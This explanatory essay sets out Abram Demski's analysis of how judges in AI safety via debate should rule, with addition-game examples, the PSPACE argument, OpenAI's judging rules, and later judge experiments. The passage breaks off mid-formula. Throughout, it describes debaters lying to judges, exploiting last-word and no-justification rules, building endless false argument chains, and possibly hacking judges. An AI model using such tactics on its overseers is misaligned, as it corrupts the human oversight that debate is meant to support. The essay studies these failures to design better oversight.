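# How Should AI Debate Be Judged? Abram Demski's Analysis of Judging Rules

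## The debate game and what the judge has to do

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then all at OpenAI, proposed a way to train AI systems to answer questions whose answers people cannot check. Two AI systems argue before a human judge, the judge picks a winner, and training makes each system better at winning. Whether this method, called debate, produces true answers depends a good deal on how the judge decides. In *How should AI debate be judged?*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski (2020) asked what rule a judge should follow so that honest argument wins. He considered the rules he could think of and found a problem with each.

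The usual way to train an AI system on human feedback is to ask people how good its output is, which works as long as they can tell. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, give the example of hiring a physicist and paying for answers according to how good they look to a layperson. The physicist then has little reason to work hard or get the answer right. An AI system that knew more physics than any human would have the same incentive if it were trained this way. Debate is like hiring a second physicist who is paid to point out the first one's mistakes.

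### The game

Two AI systems, the debaters, receive the same question. Each states an answer of its choice, which may be the same as its opponent's. (This is a free-response debate. In other versions, the debaters are assigned sides.) The debaters then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the transcript and names a winner. The reward is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each debater does best by maximising its chance of winning. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

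Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both behave honestly, instead of making them compete. But they noted that nobody has a definition of honesty to base that reward on, and that two debaters with a shared interest could agree on a consistent set of lies.

"AI Safety via Debate" uses the running example of a person who asks where to go on vacation and judges the answers. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward it until the first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge could not have listed every consideration for and against every destination, and doesn't have to. If both debaters are good at picking their strongest points, one line of argument is evidence about how the others would have gone.

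All this depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They call this an empirical question, to settle case by case. The answer depends on the judge. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) guessed that debate amplifies a judge's good or bad tendencies. A judge who gives up a bias when someone exposes it would judge better than before, while a judge who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed would train debaters to appeal to it.

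The 2018 paper contains one small experiment, in which two debaters saw a picture of a handwritten digit. The judge, an image classifier, saw only the six pixels that the debaters chose to reveal. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Given six random pixels, the judge identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. With debate, the honest side won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name its false digit at the start. With the same judge and pictures, the honest side's win rate fell to 74.4% after a modest rule change that let the liar win on any wrong guess by the judge.

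### Equilibrium and training signal

The debaters in that experiment were search procedures that looked ahead through possible moves and did not learn from game to game. The result is therefore evidence about where very good play ends up, but it leaves open whether training would get debaters there. A judging rule has to address both questions.

An equilibrium is a state of play in which neither debater can do better by changing its own strategy while the other's stays the same. In an honest equilibrium, the debaters argue truthfully and neither gains by switching to lies. The debaters learn from a training signal, which consists of wins, losses or scores. They start out arguing badly, and training shifts them toward whatever has recently won slightly more often. They will reach an honest equilibrium only if the steps toward it are also rewarded.

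A rule can easily have the equilibrium but lack the signal. Suppose the judge awards the win to a debater who gives a complete and flawless argument when the opponent does not, and otherwise tosses a coin. Two flawless debaters have no reason to change, but two weak debaters never learn to improve, because any improvement short of a flawless argument still leaves them with a coin toss. The layperson who pays the physicist by appearances has the opposite problem, giving plenty of feedback that all pushes the physicist in the wrong direction.

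Debaters that learn to play honestly may not keep doing so. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose for a while to a debater that goes back to lying. They also concede that real debaters will only come close to perfect play. They write that debaters' behavior near perfect play depends critically on the judge's instructions, especially on how much credit the judge gives for making a better argument compared with pointing out a flaw.

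### Adding up a list

Demski's worries grew out of a puzzle in the comments under Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making*, which proposes a method related to debate. The question is what a long list of numbers adds up to. The debaters can add any list, but the judge can add no more than two numbers and has no reason to believe either debater. The puzzle is how the judge can find out who is right.

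The list 12, 15, 9, 14, 10, 8, 13, 10 is an example made up for this text. Its first four numbers sum to 50 and its last four to 41, so the total is 91.

Suppose one debater claims the sum is 92. To support this, the debater has to split the list in half and state the sum of each half. The judge can add those two figures, so they must add up to 92. But the true sums of the halves add up to 91, so at least one of the stated figures is false. The other debater challenges a false one by demanding that the debate move to that sub-claim. The process then repeats on a list half as long.

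| Numbers in dispute | Sum the liar claims | Split the liar offers | True sums of the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 92 | 50 + 42 | 50 and 41 |
| 10, 8, 13, 10 | 42 | 18 + 24 | 18 and 23 |
| 13, 10 | 24 | 13 + 10 | 13 and 10 |

At the last step, the liar is defending 13 + 10 = 24, which the judge can see is wrong. Putting the error somewhere else wouldn't have helped. If the liar had said 51 and 41, the debate would have moved into the first half of the list and ended at a false sum there. If the liar had given the true halves, 50 and 41, the judge would have seen immediately that they don't add up to 92. A false total whose parts add up must have a false part, and this holds at every level until the parts are single numbers that anyone can check against the list. A debater who says 91 avoids this problem because they can give true sums at every split.

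Each challenge halves the list, so eight numbers take three levels and n numbers take about log₂(n). A list of 1,024 numbers takes ten levels, whereas a judge working alone would have to do 1,023 additions. A list of a million numbers takes about twenty levels.

An honest debater in the same game, however, might say that the total is 91, made up of 50 and 41. The opponent challenges the 41 and gets 18 and 23, then challenges the 23 and gets 13 and 10. The judge has now confirmed all three additions, but not that the first four numbers add up to 50. The only reason to believe that is that an opponent who wanted to win didn't challenge it. The saving from n steps to log₂(n) depends entirely on this inference. The commenter who posed the puzzle made the same point about Hubinger's scheme, where the transcript has to grow in proportion to the list if the judge has no reason to trust a claim about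 half of it. So a judging rule for debate must, among other things, specify what the judge should conclude when a claim goes unchallenged.

### Factored cognition and the PSPACE result

The addition game is a clear example of what the non-profit Ought calls factored cognition, the hypothesis that people can break hard questions into steps small enough for a human to check each one. Debate needs only a fairly weak form of it. According to a comment on Demski's later essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020), it is enough that the steps exist, that the debaters, rather than the human, can find them, and that the human can check each step while taking the answers below it as given. Sums can be broken down this way, but it is much less clear that most questions can. Ought's example of a hard case is a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook. A reader would normally have spent weeks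 learning the concepts by that point, but no single helper may spend more than fifteen minutes.

Where suitable steps do exist, debate can in principle go very far. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with H, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question). They then asked which questions perfect debaters could settle in front of it. With no debaters, H can settle only what it can work out alone. With one statement from one debater, it can settle any question whose "yes" answers have a proof that H can check, which is the class called NP. With two debaters taking turns, the answer to a question q is yes exactly when

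∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

This means that the first debater has an opening x₀ such that, whatever the second debater replies, the first has a further statement, and so on, until H rules for the first debater. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debates of this form cover all of PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Researchers widely believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP.

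Counting the primes below 2ⁿ is an example. There are exponentially many numbers to test, but a debater can state the total and the count for each half of the range, and the opponent can say which half is wrong. After about n rounds of this, the two are arguing over a single number, which H tests. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) later proved that, for a question of n bits, a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log n can decide everything that efficient debate can decide. One debater writes out an entire computation, the other points to one step, and the judge checks that step.

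Irving and colleagues offer the PSPACE result as an analogy, and it rests on strong assumptions. Both debaters play optimally with unlimited computing power (later proofs relax this), and the judge, though limited, never makes a mistake. A less obvious assumption is that the judging rule already fits the problem, because the theorem lets us *choose*, for any problem in PSPACE, a judge for whom optimal play gives the right answer. In the prime-counting game, H checks a few additions and one number at the end, and takes everything else as settled. An algorithm can do that, but Demski remarks in his later essay that it would be strange behaviour in a human, who would have to accept claims about enormous computations as true until someone showed otherwise.

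### Demski's question

A human judge needs instructions in ordinary language. Irving and colleagues give this sample: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." This describes the outcome everyone would like, but someone judging the addition debate also needs to know how much one exposed falsehood should count and whether to believe a sum that nobody challenged.

Demski posted his question on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, on 15 July 2020. He described the post as thinking out loud and warned that he hadn't thought that much about AI debate and might be missing basic things. He granted, for the sake of argument, debate's central assumption that finding the holes in an argument is easier than making a misleading one. He was still unconvinced because of what debate requires of the judge. For debate to work on some class of problems,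 he wrote, the judge's strategy has to make truthful play the equilibrium on those problems. It also has to give a good training signal while the debaters are still away from equilibrium, so that training can plausibly reach it. Finally, a human with some coaching must plausibly be able to follow the strategy, both in early and middle training, when the debaters argue badly, and late in training, when they argue well.

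The condition about human psychology rules out many possible instructions. If the judge is told to treat every unchallenged sum as correct, then early in training the judge will have to accept sums that are obviously made up, and that went unchallenged only because the opponent can't add yet either. If the judge is told to punish every false statement, then late in training the judge may have to punish a single slip that doesn't affect the debater's answer, even though that debater has a long record of being right. In both cases, the judge has good reason to doubt the verdict that the instructions call for. Demski began with the instruction that seems least likely to cause this problem, which is to pick the answer that seems more likely to be true.

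## A judge who picks the answer that seems likelier to be true

Under this instruction, the judge reads the whole debate and weighs everything in it as evidence. Demski calls this honest judging. It is how a Bayesian would judge, though he doesn't use that word. The judge starts with a degree of belief in each answer and adjusts it according to how well the evidence fits. Demski concluded that this is a poor rule, although he thought of it as the ideal one and it would be nice if debate worked with nothing more. He also worried that people confuse it with other rules that would work better.

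Demski objects that this rule gives debaters poor feedback. A debater who makes a good argument earns nothing for it if it doesn't change the judge's mind. Exposing an opponent's lie may earn nothing either, because one side's lie is weak evidence that the other side's answer is right, particularly when both are arguing badly. He compares this with high-school debate, where judges who voted for whichever side they believed at the end would mostly fail to reward good arguments, partly because the topics are so familiar that debaters can rarely tell the judges anything new.

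How bad the feedback gets depends on how far the judge trusts the debaters.

### The distrustful judge

Early in training, the judge has good reason to trust neither debater. In the addition game, a sub-sum from a system that can't add yet is not evidence, and neither is the opponent's denial. A debater therefore gains nothing by splitting up the sum and has no reason to learn to do it. The equilibrium is wrong as well as this early signal. Even if the debaters did learn to split up the sum, a judge who still distrusted them would not believe the unchallenged sub-sums, and without those could not tell whether the answer was 91 or 92.

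Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, had already built a mathematical model with a judge much like this one. In their model, the world is a long list of facts, and debaters take turns revealing one fact each. The judge can verify facts, so the debaters don't lie about them. After each debater has had N turns, the judge calculates the expected answer given the revealed facts. If the question depends on N facts or fewer, optimal play gives the right answer, because either debater alone could reveal them all.

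Just one more relevant fact can make the debate fail completely. One of Kovařík and Carey's examples amounts to asking whether a sum is odd or even. Someone who knows every number but one still has no idea, so a dishonest debater only has to spend its turns on something irrelevant. For a list of a million numbers, the honest debater would need a million turns, which removes the saving that made debate attractive. Their judge has no way to use high-level claims, such as a claim about half the list. Kovařík and Carey think debaters need to be able to make such claims, and that the rules should hold debaters to them later.

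Honest judging does much better in another case they analyse, where each argument is independent evidence about the answer. Each argument adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the judge's odds, regardless of order. Both debaters do best by presenting their strongest evidence, and the judge's remaining error comes only from the difference in total strength between the evidence each side had no time to present. Choosing a car by its pros and cons roughly fits this case, unlike adding up a list of numbers.

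### The trusting judge

Suppose that training has gone well and the judge knows it. In Demski's setup, the debaters answer in turn, and the second gives a different answer from the first. Debater 1 can take the true answer, which leaves debater 2 with a false one. A judge who understands this will believe debater 1 before the argument starts and will discount whatever debater 2 says in reply.

Even catching debater 1 in an outright lie may not change the verdict. Take some invented numbers. Experience has taught the judge that debater 1 is right 19 times out of 20, so the prior odds in its favour are 19 to 1. Debater 2 then proves that one of debater 1's statements is a lie. The judge reckons that a lie like that is three times likelier when debater 1's answer is wrong than when it is right. By Bayes' rule,

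posterior odds = 19 × (1/3) ≈ 6.3.

Odds of 6.3 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 86%, so an honest judge gives the win to the debater who has just been caught lying.

If each further lie counted as separate evidence of the same strength, a second lie would bring the odds down to about 2.1 to 1, and debater 1 would lose only at the third. With starting odds of 99 to 1, debater 1 would lose only at the fifth. The judge will therefore forgive more lies as the debaters get better. Demski also doubted that the judge could settle on a figure like "three times likelier". If debaters at equilibrium never lie, the judge has no experience of what a lie means, and a lie might be a slip with no bearing on the answer.

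On this account, honest judging gives a poor signal when the debaters are either very dishonest or very honest, and nothing keeps them perfectly honest once training has made them so. Demski allowed that a moderately trusting judge might do better, but he wanted to see an argument for that.

In experiments on questions with no established right answer, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports a significant bias toward the second debater. Kovařík and Carey's model also predicts an advantage for the last speaker. They suggest that if swapping the order of argument changes the payoffs a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. This advantage comes from arguing last, whereas Demski's bias comes from answering first and appears only once the judge has learned that first answers are usually right, so the two could easily coexist.

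Better evidence that judges trust too much comes from Elasky and Nakasako's *Inference-Time Generative Debates on Coding and Reasoning Tasks for Scalable Oversight* (2026). They had two debaters write their own solutions to programming problems. A weaker model then judged each solution and could accept both or reject both. The judge accepted 30% of the wrong solutions when it saw only the solutions, 39% when each debater also argued for its own solution without replying to the other, and 90% after a debate. When both solutions were wrong, the judge's verdicts were right 62% of the time after separate speeches and 11% of the time after a debate. Their explanation is that a judge who watches two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right.

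Later the same year, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. This time one debater proposed a solution and the other, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. Adding the critic helped in three pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a measure of how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones. The judges in those pairings nearly always worked through the problem themselves before ruling. The other two judges did so less often when there was a critic, and tended to summarise the critic's opinion as testimony. One of them did its own checking in 67–82% of the reviewed verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. In these two pairings the critic was also no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, so with only five pairings it is hard to say whether the judge's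 checking or the critic's ability made the difference.

The successful judges are fairly close to Demski's middle ground, since they treat an objection as a reason to check and believe it after checking. This works for a bug in a program, which a weak judge can often confirm once someone points to it. It helps less when a judge who can add only two numbers has to assess a claim about half a million of them. The debaters also weren't learning from the verdicts in either experiment, so neither experiment shows what debaters would learn from such a judge.

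People may handle this better than weak models do, as the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests. The paper's results for AI judges were mixed. In one condition, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though that drop could be chance. Debate helped more where initial confidence was lower, as one would expect from the arithmetic of prior odds.

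### Giving each debater a side

Three days after Demski posted his question, Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, answered that the judge should state an honest opinion. If the debaters learn too little from wins and losses early on, she wrote, they could be given other data. They could start by learning from human debates, or they could observe people for a long time and learn to predict human behaviour in general, including the judge's rulings. A debater trained this way would have some idea of what persuades the judge before its first debate.

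This is a reasonable answer to the problem of early training, but it leaves the trusting judge as biased as before. Kosoy, it turned out, had been imagining a different game. She had always thought of debate as a yes/no question, with one debater arguing for "yes" and the other for "no". If nobody picks the sides according to which is true, the judge starts with no reason to believe one debater over the other. With the same invented numbers but even prior odds, one caught lie leaves the liar at 1 to 3, or 25%, and the liar loses. The judge may still have a strong opinion about the question itself.

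Demski agreed that assigned sides greatly reduce his worries about honest judging. With assigned sides, one debater is always defending the false answer, so it no longer makes sense to speak of an equilibrium in which debaters tell the truth. Success then means that debates, given enough time, usually expose false claims convincingly.

Kosoy also dropped the assumption that causes problems for the distrustful judge. She was sceptical of factored cognition and was content with questions whose answers a person can fully follow. An AI system might still be superhuman at these because it could find the answers much faster than all of humanity. The judge can then check the whole argument instead of accepting sub-sums unchecked. Demski said he felt a lot better about this version. But it gives up the enormous computations of the PSPACE result, and Kosoy still worried that a system scaled up indefinitely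 would find strange ways to hack its judges.

Demski credits Misha Yagudin with the objection that assigned sides are a problem because real questions are rarely binary. Many complex questions that look like yes/no questions have answers like "it depends" or "both are wrong", and often the most useful thing an adviser can do is point out a false assumption in the question. Debaters assigned to "yes" and "no" can't give such answers, and their debates are likely to turn into arguments about what the question means.

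Assigning sides could also train a system to argue deliberately for wrong answers. Elasky and Nakasako let their debaters choose their positions to avoid this. Irving and colleagues likewise saw it as an advantage of their original game that no debater has to lie or is rewarded specifically for fooling the human.

Most of the experimental support for debate nevertheless comes from studies that assign sides. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system tries to convince the judge. Debate did better on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or a wrong one. This comparison somewhat overstates debate's advantage because, as Elasky and colleagues point out, a consultant is artificially weak when it has to defend an answer it would never have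 given. In the 2025 experiments on beliefs, models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already held, although their arguments for the opposite positions got higher ratings for quality.

### Letting the debaters choose

Anyone who wants free-response debate and an honest judge has to deal with both the bias toward the first answer and the debaters' tendency to give the same answer.

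Kosoy first suggested letting the debaters agree. The judge picks whichever answer seems likelier and flips a coin if the answers are equally good, so both debaters do best to answer truthfully. She thought a more elegant variant was to have the judge state a probability p₁ that the first answer is correct and a probability p₂ that the second is. Debater 1 then receives p₁ − p₂ and debater 2 receives p₂ − p₁. Irving and colleagues had suggested a similar graded score to discourage a losing debater from gambling on long shots.

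Grading helps with the forgiven lie. In the invented example, a plain verdict does not penalise debater 1 for the lie, but the graded reward drops from 0.90 to 0.73 if the two answers are the only possibilities. The penalty shrinks as trust grows. At prior odds of 999 to 1, the same lie lowers the reward only from 0.998 to 0.994. Kosoy herself also noticed that as the answers improve, the judge may get used to giving high scores and stop scrutinising the arguments, even when the game treats both debaters alike.

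Demski objected that debaters learn nothing when they give identical answers. In practice both debaters are usually the same neural network, so they are likely to agree from the start, well before their answers are any good. He had therefore assumed that a tie should go to debater 1, which forces debater 2 to give a different answer but brings back the first-answer bias. Kosoy replied that a learning algorithm has no reason to stop looking for something better when it gets a reward of zero on a scale from −1 to +1. She accepted that debaters who agree have no incentive to find flaws in each other's answers.

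Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, proposed discarding ties by sampling again or moving on to another question whenever both debaters give the same answer. If nearly all answers come out the same, he added, training is probably finished. Demski didn't think agreement was such a good sign. Moving on would mean never training on questions where the debaters share a mistake, and staying on the question could take a great deal of sampling. Suppose a network gives its usual answer 98% of the time and one rival answer otherwise. Only about one pair in 25 will differ. Training may well remove even that variety, because most alternatives to the usual answer are worse, and the network can't yet defend the rare one that is better.

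Shah offered two more tools for this. Importance sampling draws different answers more often than the network would give them, then gives each less weight in training to compensate. An entropy bonus adds a small reward for varied answers, and the designers phase out the reward as training goes on. Shah considered this an ordinary exploration problem that simple machine-learning tricks should solve, and Demski conceded that some version would probably work. Neither tool addresses the problem of a judge who knows which debater usually tells the truth.

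The debaters could still answer in order, but without the judge knowing who went first. Demski thought this mostly solved his problem, as long as the order stays secret. But a debater might argue that its opponent's answer looks like one chosen after seeing the other. Irving and colleagues had also suggested letting each debater read the other's internal activations, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover. A debater with that access could show the judge that its opponent had already seen an answer when it chose its own. Keeping the judge impartial would then mean giving up a valuable check on lying.

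A proposal by Scott Garrabrant, also an alignment researcher, drops the shared question. One side defends a claim A and the other a claim B, which may have nothing to do with each other. Each side also criticises the other's defence, and the judge decides which side did better overall. The two claims will almost never coincide, and neither side has to defend whatever answer the other left. Demski thought this resolved his issue completely. He also liked that it exposes a hidden difficulty in judging whether two answers conflict. If an engineer and an economist both answer a question about irrigation, for example, it may be very hard to say whether they disagree, and Garrabrant's game doesn't require anyone to settle that.

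The drawback is that the resulting system is odd to use. It learns to defend claims but not to answer questions, so the user has to ask it to defend something like "you will convince me that the best forecast for tomorrow is the first one you mention". Shah thought it would be meaningfully easier to compare two answers to the same question than two unrelated claims. Kosoy pointed out that a judge who has grown used to good arguments can be just as lax when the claims are unrelated.

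Her own final proposal uses four AI systems. A coin flip that only A₁ and A₂ see makes one of them the proponent and the other the opponent. Each writes an answer and then drops out. B₁ and B₂ debate the answers, and the judge gives each answer a probability of being correct. Suppose A₁ is the proponent, and the judge gives A₁'s answer a probability of p₁ = 0.8 and A₂'s answer p₂ = 0.3.

| System | Part in the debate | Reward | In this example |
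|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | Proponent, writes answer 1 | p₁ | 0.8 |
| A₂ | Opponent, writes answer 2 | −p₁ | −0.8 |
| B₁ | Argues for answer 1 | p₁ − p₂ | 0.5 |
| B₂ | Argues for answer 2 | p₂ − p₁ | −0.5 |

The proponent does best with an answer that the judge will believe. The opponent's reward doesn't depend on p₂, so its answer helps it only by making the proponent's answer look worse, which repeating that answer wouldn't do. The judge knows that one of the two answers comes from an opponent but doesn't know which. B₁ and B₂ can't prove which one it is, provided that they can read each other's internals but not those of A₁ and A₂, but they could still try to guess from the answers, as in the simpler scheme with hidden order.

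Hiding the order and flipping a secret coin both remove the judge's reason to trust one side more than the other. This helps when a question is small enough to explain in full. On a question like the million-number sum, it makes the trusting judge distrustful again, leaving them with a transcript of sub-sums and no reason to believe any of them. Christiano expected judging to end up close to honest if debate works, but he saw that as a result of debate working, not as part of the argument that it does.

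## Rules that punish lies or let unchallenged claims stand

An honest judge may forgive a proven lie or disbelieve a true sub-sum, and debaters learn the wrong lesson either way. A natural fix is to limit the judge with set rules for what to do when a debater refutes a claim, lies or leaves a claim unchallenged. Demski considered two such rules in his post. Christiano replied with another, and Demski proposed his own scoring system later that year.

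### Rewarding the last word

In high-school debate, a statement counts as right if nobody opposes it and wrong if somebody refutes it, unless somebody refutes the refutation, and so on. Under this rule, the judge of the addition game has a reason to accept a sub-sum that nobody opposes, which an honest judge did not have.

If unchallenged claims stand, the debater with the last turn can win by lying. Suppose the honest debater has given 50 and 41, and the debater who claims 92 replies last, saying that the first four numbers add up to 51. Nobody has a turn left to oppose this, so 92 wins. If the honest debater had one more turn, 91 would have won. Demski called this a terrible rule because it basically rewards getting in the last word, and he didn't examine it further.

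### Punishing the first falsehood

Irving and colleagues wrote that a debater who switches arguments admits defeat. If the debater who recommended Alaska responds to an objection by recommending Hawaii instead, it should lose, because Bali was already a good enough answer to Alaska. Demski took this as a hint of a stricter rule, under which the first debater to state a falsehood loses. The judge decides what counts as a falsehood, perhaps with the help of the opponent's arguments. If neither debater states one, the judge rules honestly, as before. Demski liked this rule at first because it seemed to train debaters to stay honest for longer and longer.

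Demski changed his mind, and explained why with a mock debate. Debater 1 claims that the list sums to 92. When debater 2 asks for evidence, debater 1 replies that it has no incentive to give any. Debater 2 says that the sum is 91, made up of 50 and 41. Debater 1 calls this a lie but won't say which figure is wrong. It points out that the judge trusts it more, because the first debater is usually the honest one, and that there isn't enough time to add up the whole list. Debater 1 wins by default because it has said nothing that anyone can refute.

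Debater 2 can't do much about this, because the judge can't recognise 92 as false and has no reason to believe debater 2's own sub-sums. A liar gets caught in the addition game only if they offer a split, and this rule gives them no reason to offer one.

Hiding who answered first would remove debater 1's advantage, but it still wouldn't give either debater a reason to explain its answer. The safest policy is to state only a number, because every extra figure is another chance to lose. Suppose an honest debater gets one figure in a hundred wrong, in a way its opponent can show to the judge. If it backs up its total with twenty more figures, it has an 18% chance of making at least one such mistake, and the judge still can't confirm the total.

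### Counting down the depth

The day after Demski's post, Christiano suggested a rule in which the judge's treatment of unchallenged claims depends on how much debate depth remains. If none remains, the judge makes a best guess based on what the debaters said. If the remaining depth is N + 1 and nobody challenges anything, the judge gives the best answer assuming that each debater could have defended each of its statements in a debate of depth N.

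In the addition game, this works from the bottom up. At depth 0, the judge can check a claim about two numbers by adding them. At depth 1, a debater can support a claim about four numbers by stating the sums of two pairs. If the opponent lets both sums stand, the judge assumes they would have survived a debate of depth 0, where the judge would have checked them. Depth 2 is then enough for a claim about eight numbers, and so on. The liar gains little by claiming at the last moment that four numbers add up to 51. No depth remains and the judge can't check four numbers, so the opponent's silence at that point, Christiano wrote, means nothing.

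Demski also proposed a rule for debaters who refuse to explain their answers. If one debater justifies its answer and the other neither justifies its own nor challenges that justification, the first debater wins. A debater can win with a dishonest justification at first, but its opponent will eventually learn to challenge it.

Christiano acknowledged that the judge's assumption would not always be true. It is false early in training, and even late in training the judge knows only that neither debater expects to gain much by challenging the other. He saw the basic open research question as what a judge can conclude from learning that two rival answers are both defensible at depth N. The hope is that the conclusions get stronger as N grows.

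Demski complained that the rule covered only debates in which nobody challenges anything. Christiano then referred him to the rules OpenAI was using at the end of 2019.

### OpenAI's instructions to judges

Barnes and colleagues had people play the debaters, mostly on short but confusing physics questions. One person argued honestly for the right answer and the other argued for a wrong one. In the first debates, which were free-form, the dishonest debater could often dodge questions, pretend not to understand them or steer the discussion elsewhere. Even very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate didn't reliably find the right answer. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes, so it wrote stricter rules.

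In each round, both debaters make a short argument of two to four claims and then object to parts of the other's argument. Each debater then concedes or challenges each objection to its own argument. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the remaining depth drops by one. When the depth runs out or no challenged objections remain, the judge decides who won the final round, and that debater wins the debate. The judge may read earlier rounds, but only to understand what the final claims mean. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose which challenged objection to pursue.

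Narrowing the debate like this made ambiguity a bigger problem, because a liar could reinterpret a phrase to suit whichever part of its argument came under attack. The team addressed this with cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy can't know how the argument has developed since. In their sample debate, a liar claims there are two primes "between 5 and 10". If the range includes 5, the primes are 5 and 7, but then the liar's total counts 5 twice. If the range starts above 5, the only prime is 7. The honest debater asks an earlier copy which range it meant and attacks accordingly. With human debaters, the team could only approximate the copies, for example by having a teammate wait outside the room.

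The judge should assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest and never misleads. A debater therefore loses if there is compelling evidence that it lied or misled, and the judge can take anything both debaters agree on as true. These rules avoid the trusting judge's problem of forgiving a lie. They also spare the judge from weighing the overall strength of two long arguments, which Barnes and colleagues considered much harder than spotting a lie.

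They admit that the assumption may be false, but argue that only optimal play matters. Suppose an honest debater wins more than half the time against every dishonest strategy. Under optimal play, two equally placed debaters should each win half the time. If one of them lied, the other could win more than half the time by being honest, so lying can't be part of optimal play. This argument doesn't depend on what the judge does when both debaters lie.

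But it makes a large difference to training, which starts with two debaters who are both unreliable. Barnes and colleagues write that they hadn't fully resolved how the assumption would affect machine learning. One concern was that a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives weak debaters too little to learn from. A commenter on their writeup suggests that debaters may still gradually learn to lie less, because when both lie, the one who lies more blatantly will tend to get caught first. The commenter warns that this depends on how judges treat lies about irrelevant points, since a debater who is about to get caught will start arguing that the point doesn't matter. The physics debates couldn't settle this, because the debaters were people who already knew how to argue.

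The team told the judge to assume, if a debate ended with every objection conceded, that each objection would probably have succeeded. Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure this was wrong. A debater with a 10% chance of winning should make any objection that has a better chance than that, even if it will probably fail. Its opponent should challenge the objection only if that improves its own chances. So the meaning of a concession depends on the debaters' strategies, which in turn depend on how the judge interprets concessions.

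### Arguments that never reach the bottom

Demski said the OpenAI document was what he had needed to see, though it didn't resolve all his confusions. He still wondered why the debaters should know when the debate will end. If they know, they can say something indefensible on the last turn, something that nobody could refute in a single turn on the turn before that, and so on. He suggested ending debates at random, with the same chance of stopping after every turn, so that every statement faces the same expected scrutiny.

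Christiano's rule already discounts late claims. He replied that at depth 0, a judge who hears "X because Y and Z" shouldn't accept X unless Y, Z and the step from them to X are self-evident. Ending the debate at a random point would make this discounting harder, since the judge could no longer tell how many challenges an unchallenged claim would have had to survive.

Demski was more worried about arguments that never reach a claim the judge can check. A debater might argue in a circle too large for the debate to expose, or build a chain of argument so long that the debate never reaches its flaw. He gave an example in the comments under *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, which is easiest to follow if the judge can count up or down by one but can't add. A liar says that 2 + 2 = 5 because 2 + 3 = 6, and subtracts one from each side to get there. If challenged, it says that 2 + 3 = 6 because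 2 + 4 = 7, and it can go on like this forever, since each step is valid but relies on another false claim.

Christiano thought that such arguments wouldn't appeal to the judge, because if the last claim is very uncertain, the first becomes uncertain too. The honest debater can say that 2 + 2 is one more than 2 + 1, which is one more than 2, and each of those steps ends in something the judge can count. A commenter who had worked on OpenAI's newer rules similarly argued that an answer whose argument reaches claims the judge can check within the available depth will beat one whose argument doesn't. The worry remains when no answer has an argument short enough to do this.

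The liar also has to let the debate examine the honest argument, but Demski's liar raises its own endless chain as an objection and tries to keep the debate on it. Rohin Shah preferred rules that make each debater attack the other's argument specifically. When Demski pointed out that OpenAI's rules didn't guarantee this, Shah suggested exploring both arguments in parallel, which would take twice the work.

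By the end of the first discussion, Demski thought debate could meet all his concerns if it dropped its link to factored cognition and aimed for something less ambitious. Christiano said he mostly cared about the ambitious version, but Demski worked out the less ambitious one.

### Scoring every turn

*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* starts from a hypothesis by Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, that if an outcome violates a person's values, somebody could explain to that person why. Demski calls such an explanation a defeater and extends the hypothesis to say that every bad argument, including every bad defeater, has a defeater. The judge he has in mind can check things but is easy to manipulate. In his example, a judge choosing a travel route approves any route that the AI system calls "democratic" or "peaceful" without checking the distance, but corrects the mistake when somebody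 explains it.

One debater makes a proposal, and the two take turns until neither has more to say or the debate stops at random. After each turn, the judge evaluates the new statement on its merits, assuming that nobody will defeat it. If the statement seems to defeat the previous one decisively, its speaker earns 1 point and the previous speaker loses 2. Conceding or saying something unconvincing earns 0.

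In Demski's example, a person finds $100. The first debater recommends buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and recommends bringing donuts to work instead. This convinces the judge, so the first debater scores −2 and the second +1. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious for donuts. This convinces the judge too, the second debater concedes, and both finish on −1.

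The penalty of 2 is meant to make a beaten debater concede. Suppose it can still think of a lie that will convince the judge for one turn. It gets 1 point immediately. With probability p the debate then stops and the debater keeps the point. Otherwise its opponent refutes the lie, and it loses L points. If conceding is worth 0, the lie is worth

1 − L(1 − p).

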